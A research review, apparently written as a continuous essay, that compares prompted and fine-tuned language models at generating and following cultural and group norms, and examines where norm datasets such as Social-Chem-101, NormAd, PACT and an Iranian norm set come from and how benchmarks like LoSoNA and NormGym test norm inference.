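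Newer models still often fail to follow unstated norms. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro as planners for a simulated agent. The planners followed the unstated norm in 24.7% of trials without guidance, 43.9% with a broad reminder such as "traffic rules" and 63.8% with the exact rule. For Gemini, a plain description of the relevant objects and people raised compliance from 21.6% to 67.1% without mentioning any norm. This suggests that Gemini could often supply the norm itself once the relevant facts were pointed out.

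The broad reminder alone raised Gemini's compliance to 43.5%, close to the 50.2% it reached with Zhao and colleagues' trained norm generator. They didn't test the obvious alternative of asking Gemini to name the applicable norm before planning.

How much a prompt helps depends on the model. *LoSoNA* (2026) tests whether models adapt to the local norms of a group conversation. A prompt that drew attention to norms raised Claude Fable 5's accuracy by 34.2 points, to 81.6%, and greatly helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it didn't help every one of the eight models. The benchmark has only 38 scenarios, so the exact gains are uncertain. Still, testing a model with a single prompt is a poor way to judge what it can do without norm training.

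Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, compared prompting and training on the same model. They had models derive norms from a few World Values Survey results for each of 18 countries, then tested how closely the models' answers to other survey questions matched each country's majority. A 14B-parameter model scored 65.55 out of 100 unaided, 66.90 after training on reasoning that used the norms, and 68.24 with the norms in its prompt. The gain from putting norms in the prompt grew with model size, from 0.44 points for a 7B model to 2.69 for the 14B model. Larger models generally wrote more useful norms.

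The differences are small, and the prompted model had the advantage of access to the norms during the test. The task also involved answering survey questions rather than writing norms for a situation. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that models should learn norms through training. A larger model may need norm data as much as a small one does, and make better use of it in the prompt.

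Fine-tuned models do better against prompted ones when the task is to reproduce a particular group's labels. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) compared a fine-tuned BERT model with several prompted models at detecting moral content in Reddit comments. BERT scored an F1 of 0.808 for detecting any moral content, against 0.774 for Claude Sonnet 4. For comments about care, the scores were 0.706 and 0.610. This fits Delphi's continued lead on its own data, but neither result shows much about how well models write norms.

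Training methods have also improved since the early generators. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) reports that Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B wrote better rules of thumb when trained to name the moral foundation involved, such as care or fairness, before writing the rule. But training hasn't solved the problem of unfamiliar norms. In *NormGym*, agents learned hidden norms from their own violations but not from watching others follow or break them, and training did little to change that.

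### What a fair test would hold constant

A fairer NormCraft comparison would give the prompted model access to all 1,290 examples used to train the other model, instead of just three. Far more than three examples fit in a current model's prompt. The prompt could include the complete examples most similar to each question, a method that improved GPT-4's moral verdicts in Rodionov and colleagues' study. The search that lowered SafeWorld scores supplied norms without the scenes they belonged to.

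The researchers would also need to keep formatting errors from determining the result. They could restrict each model to tokens that keep the JSON valid, or repair simple errors the same way for every generator. They should score any remaining failures the same way on every benchmark and report the failure rates beside the scores.

Each generator should produce the same number of norms, since a longer list favours Coverage and a shorter one favours Faithfulness. People who know the culture could then judge whether the unmatched claims are true. In SafeWorld, Yin and colleagues included an automatic version of this check that searches online sources for each claim.

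Judging by the spread in the 50-question sample, the human evaluation would need about 800 questions to reliably detect a four-point difference in Faithfulness, more than the 483 in NormCraft's SafeWorld test. The researchers should use models of 27B or above, because training added least at that scale and nobody has yet compared trained models of that size with a prompt containing examples.

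## Whose norms each method reproduces

A generator trained on Social-Chem-101 reproduces the norms of 137 crowdworkers, nearly all of whom had lived in the United States for a long time. This source is narrow, but researchers can trace a doubtful norm back to it.

A prompted model draws on far more people than a fine-tuned generator does. Its pretraining text contains family arguments, advice columns, travel guides and encyclopedia entries from much of the world, but outsiders rarely know how much of each went in. Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *No Culture Left Behind* that researchers lack the training details of closed models such as ChatGPT. Even a full list of the training text wouldn't show whose norms the model reproduces, because a norm it writes may blend thousands of passages.

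Training after pretraining complicates this further. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces PACT, a benchmark in which a model must choose between a local norm and a person's conflicting preference. At an American restaurant, for instance, the diner can tip 15–20% or round the bill to the nearest dollar. The paper compares open models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Tuning made Llama much more likely to favor the preference and Qwen slightly more likely, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to favor the norm. Two models could therefore encode the same customs but treat them as more or less binding because their developers tuned them differently.

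Broad pretraining also doesn't guarantee even coverage of cultures. In *NormAd*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) asked models whether conduct in short scenes from 75 countries was acceptable. In one scene set in Egypt, a guest cleans his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal, although the custom there is to leave a little food. Larger models and better tuning raised the scores, but the gains were bigger for English-speaking and European countries, whose norms the models already handled best, than for African and Islamic ones such as Saudi Arabia.

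The true-or-false test in *No Culture Left Behind* gives a more favorable result. ChatGPT's F1 score was 93.6 for countries with plenty of text, such as France and Japan, and 92.1 for countries with little, such as Laos and Bhutan. But the true statements came from Wikipedia, which developers routinely include in pretraining, and a language model invented the false ones, such as a Bhutanese tradition of wearing "Khyenkhor Robes". Spotting an invented garment is easier than knowing a norm, such as what to do with the last of the food at dinner.

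### Have the large models read the corpora?

Social-Chem-101 has been free to download since 2020, so large models may have been trained on it. If they have, comparing a prompted model with a generator trained on the corpus partly means comparing norms drawn from the same source.

The original GPT-3 can't have been trained on the corpus, because Brown and colleagues described that model several months before the corpus came out. Later models could have been. *NormGym* uses invented norms on the grounds that a model could plausibly have learned the knowledge in benchmarks like this one during pretraining. That precaution is sensible, but it isn't evidence that any model did learn it. No published comparison of trained and prompted norm generators appears to check whether one did.

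GPT-4 matched the workers' judgments only 79.5% of the time on Delphi's data, most of which comes from Social-Chem-101. This is some indirect evidence against wholesale memorisation, because a model that had memorised the judgments should have done better. GPT-4 could still have been trained on the corpus and picked up the corpus's general outlook.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give a model a situation from the corpus and the first few words of a worker's rule, then count how often it finishes the rule word for word. They would need new rules by similar workers as a control, since an opening like "It's rude to" has a limited number of likely endings and the model could guess some of them.

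### Norms from Chinese conversations

NormSage was meant to avoid the American focus of the corpora. Fung and colleagues tested whether the norms it produced from Chinese conversations were as good as those from English ones. Raters had to be native speakers of the conversation's language, though GPT-3 wrote all the norms in English.

The Chinese and English norms scored similarly, and both got 4.6 out of 5 for correctness. The Chinese norms did slightly worse on relevance (4.3 against 4.5) and slightly better on form (4.8 against 4.5) and relatableness (4.8 against 4.7). The largest gap was in insightfulness, where the Chinese norms scored 3.8 and the English ones 4.2. Fung and colleagues suggest that films and series are more creative than ordinary conversation, which would make the norms drawn from them more insightful.

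Equal correctness scores don't show that GPT-3 reproduced Chinese norms as well as American ones. Different raters may use a five-point scale differently. More importantly, a norm can be correct in China without being specific to China. Of the 20,500 norms in NormSage's collection, only 1,250, or about 6%, are specific to a culture. "Listen to others and give them a chance to speak" would get a good correctness score almost anywhere. If GPT-3 wrote mostly norms of this kind, it would score well for correctness in both languages and perhaps a little lower for insight.

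Swapping the raters would help interpret the original result. If Chinese raters found the norms from American television just as correct for China, that result would be very weak evidence about Chinese culture.

### Why recognising a norm doesn't make it true

The culture-matching test comes closer to showing whose norms each method reproduces because it uses only norms about named cultures. Annotators in this test matched unlabelled norms to the right culture 80% of the time.

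The choice of pairs made the task easier. Fung and colleagues ran a language-inference model over pairs of norms from different cultures, kept those it classified as contradictory, and drew ten at random for each of the four cultural comparisons. The test therefore excluded norms on which the cultures agree or differ only in degree. One printed contrast, which someone who knows no Pakistanis could get right, is that a Pakistani bride and groom may not meet until their wedding day, while a British couple will have met before.

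A small calculation shows how far popular images could carry the result. Suppose a share $t$ of the pairs fits an image that the annotators already have of the two cultures, and that they match all of those pairs as the image suggests and guess on the others. Their accuracy is

$$A = t + \frac{1 - t}{2}.$$

An accuracy of 80% requires $t = 0.6$, so annotators with no reliable knowledge could reach the reported score if three-fifths of the pairs fit a familiar image. The formula doesn't include whether the norms are true, and a true but surprising norm would lower the score.

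The norms may reflect stereotypes because of their sources. The norm about Pakistani weddings comes from *Citizen Khan*, a British comedy, and a norm about heavy Taiwanese lunches comes from *Fresh off the Boat*, an American one. The annotators gave the norms in this test an average rating of 4.1 out of 5, but raters who share a stereotype will tend to approve it.

Agreement among raters can be misleading for the same reason. Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 of their scenarios. Each person said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. Agreement was lowest when people judged scenarios from their own country. This fits earlier psychological research showing that people see more variety within their own group than in others. Raters who agree that a foreign norm is correct may agree because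 they know only a simplified version of it.

Every scenario in that study set a norm against a preference, so people could accept that the norm exists and still disagree about whether to follow it. Even so, the result makes it risky to treat agreement among outsiders as confirmation.

### What Iranian reviewers changed

Native speakers can correct a model's draft norms before they enter a dataset, as Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) did for Iran in *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?* They tried ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini and Claude on a sample of 100 norms and chose Claude because its norms were more specific to Iran. Their prompts listed settings, including mosques, and they aimed for norms that are common in Iran but might surprise outsiders.

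Claude drafted 2,100 norms. Three native Farsi speakers removed 600 of them (29%) as irrelevant, repetitive or nonsensical. They also edited others, but Saffari and colleagues don't say how many in their account of the review, so the share removed or edited is at least 29% and probably higher. This share isn't an error rate, because the reviewers removed repetitive norms even if they were accurate.

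The reviewers later added 199 norms, some for cases where the right label depended on who was acting. For example, singing and dancing loudly in a bazaar is normal for men but taboo for women. The final dataset has 1,699 norms, of which 44% are specific to Iran.

Claude had also labelled each draft as expected, normal or taboo, but Saffari and colleagues didn't use any of these labels. Three annotators labelled the norms from scratch, and the majority decided. They agreed well on what is taboo (76%) but much less on what is normal (38%). All three were Muslims raised in Iran, and two were men. Only seven of the norms depend on ethnicity. The dataset therefore reflects the judgment of a few Iranians, who chose mostly from norms Claude had suggested.

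The researchers then tested how well models could reproduce the labels. GPT-4o, told that the setting was Iran, got an F1 score of 0.61 on general norms and 0.55 on Iran-specific ones. For example, it labelled a woman travelling abroad without her husband's permission "expected", while the annotators had labelled it "taboo". Saffari and colleagues describe the gap as a significant struggle with Iranian norms. That is a bit strong, because a larger share of the Iran-specific norms are labelled "normal", a label GPT-4o handled badly throughout. If the general norms had the same mix of labels as the Iran-specific ones, GPT-4o would score about 0.58 on them, so the mix accounts for roughly half the gap.

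GPT-4o's F1 score for the label "normal" was only 0.19 for general norms and 0.16 for Iran-specific ones, compared with 0.75 or more for "expected" and "taboo". A model that rarely recognises conduct as merely tolerated will describe a society as stricter or more uniform than it is. The annotators also found "normal" the hardest label, so some of the model's errors are cases on which Iranians themselves disagree.

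### Where NormCraft's norms came from

Zhang and colleagues took the 610 norm statements behind NormCraft's training data from PACT's options for following the local culture. PACT's norms came from two older datasets, *NormAd* and CultureAtlas (introduced in *No Culture Left Behind*).

*NormAd* draws on the Cultural Atlas, a website that several Australian organisations set up to teach the Australian public about other cultures. Its pages draw on interviews with communities around the world, and community experts, religious leaders and academics review them. The Cultural Atlas is unrelated to CultureAtlas, which draws on Wikipedia, including pages translated from the main language of each culture. CultureAtlas's builders started with 907,000 sentences and kept about 21,000 that describe norms a visitor might break.

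| Dataset | Source of its norms | Work done by models | Checks by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NormAd* | Cultural Atlas | GPT-4-turbo rewrote the customs as rules of thumb and scenes | Crowdworkers checked 300 of 2,633 items |
| CultureAtlas | Wikipedia | A language model selected sentences | Five judges checked ten samples from each processing step |
| PACT | *NormAd* and CultureAtlas | GPT-4o wrote preferences that conflict with the norms | Four annotators checked a sample |
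| NormCraft's training data | PACT | Claude wrote scenes and the norms to learn from them | None reported |

The human checks mostly tested whether the models carried out their tasks faithfully. *NormAd*'s crowdworkers, who came from the United States, Mexico and India, checked whether a rule followed from the Cultural Atlas text and whether the scene fitted the rule. On average, they endorsed these links 84.2% of the time. PACT's annotators confirmed that the preferences were plausible and the scenarios clear. The judges for CultureAtlas did assess whether statements were correct, and passed 93.2% of the finished ones. But they had ties to the United States, China, Korea and India, while the dataset covers 193 countries.

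For most of these norms, the Cultural Atlas's contributors or Wikipedia's editors decided what a society expects. The Cultural Atlas explains cultures to outsiders, so it probably favours customs that are distinctive and easy to state. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that covering 124 countries and regions doesn't make the norms representative of any of them. They also used one family of models to write and review the scenes, so assumptions those models share could have survived the review.

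NormCraft therefore doesn't show either that models can do without norms collected by people or that its generator's output comes from those norms. The generator's scores suggest that training mainly taught it how to select and phrase a norm. If so, most of the customs in its output come from Qwen's pretraining, and nobody can trace them to the Cultural Atlas or any other source.

Other recent projects also start from documents written by people. *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark of cultural reasoning, also takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas. *CCBENCH* has a model extract health norms from published profiles of six cultures, including Nepali and Maori, and instructs it to derive every norm from the document. Readers can therefore check each norm against its source. However, when several benchmarks rely on one website, a mistake there can appear in all of them, and a model's good result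 on one will seem to be confirmed by the others.

*CultureForest* takes its norms from a human source, the Cultural Atlas, but still relies on a model's judgment for their strictness. The Atlas doesn't measure how strict each norm is, so *CultureForest* estimates this with a prompt that asks whether breaking the norm is ever acceptable. Pham and colleagues had already relied more heavily on a model for Multi-Cultural Norm Base, where ChatGPT wrote the norms without any source text.

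### Norms that belong to one group

A group of friends, an office or a care home also has its own norms. No corpus records them, and pretraining data can't contain them if the group has never written about them. The only evidence of these norms is how the group's members behave.

*LoSoNA* tests whether a model can pick up a group's hidden norm from its chat. The model reads a conversation in which people follow the norm, then writes the next message. For example, friends in one kind of group answer bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy, and friends in another answer yes-or-no questions with one word.

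The researchers generated the chats, curated them by hand and kept 38. They wanted scenarios where a chatbot's default behavior would violate the group's norm, so they had Gemini 3 Pro Preview answer the last message without seeing anyone follow the norm, and dropped the scenario if the reply already complied. By design, the benchmark is full of groups that don't behave like a polite assistant.

Averaged over eight models, at least two of three replies followed the norm in 33.2% of scenarios. Asking the models to fit the group's tone and habits made little difference (32.2%). Telling them that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant raised the average to 46.1%, mostly because of two models. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36.8% to 84.2% and Claude Fable 5 did almost as well, while GPT-5.5 hardly changed and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse.

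Gemini's result should be read with some caution because Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge and a closely related model had screened the scenarios. The 95% interval for its gain is 32 to 63 points. But even a 32-point gain is large for one added hint, and it suggests that the model could identify the norm but did not check for it without the hint.

The norms in *LoSoNA* are familiar, such as being brief or not apologising, so a model only has to work out which one the group follows. *NormGym* uses 50 arbitrary norms, so a model can't rely on knowing them already. A newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café, where it has to order or sit down and then leave. Hidden norms might forbid using a particular door or require the queue to bend. When anyone breaks a norm, a red cross appears on them for one step. After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without breaking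 any norms, which the benchmark calls joint success.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. Sol reached 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so following a norm was not the main difficulty. The best human participants reached 88%.

In one run, Sol believed that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It held this belief even after observing other agents make 173 moves that broke the supposed rule without penalty. It dropped the belief only when it received a penalty itself, which was typical of the models.

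The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Joint success rose from 0% to 13.7% when the training combined choosing permitted actions with judging other agents' actions. Training on either task alone gave 2% or less. If the test used three trials per norm, as the main evaluation did for each condition, 13.7% is seven successes out of 51. The trained model still almost never revised its beliefs after watching others, which is the ability a newcomer needs most.

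Both benchmarks test whether models can infer and follow norms, which is a different task from writing them. In *LoSoNA*, a model can pass by copying the group's short replies without being able to state the rule. *NormGym* also checks the newcomer's written beliefs, but the main score depends on behaviour. Researchers could test norm writing by showing a model the same kind of chats, asking it to state the group's rule, and having the group's members judge its answer. This would require real groups, because *LoSoNA*'s are invented.
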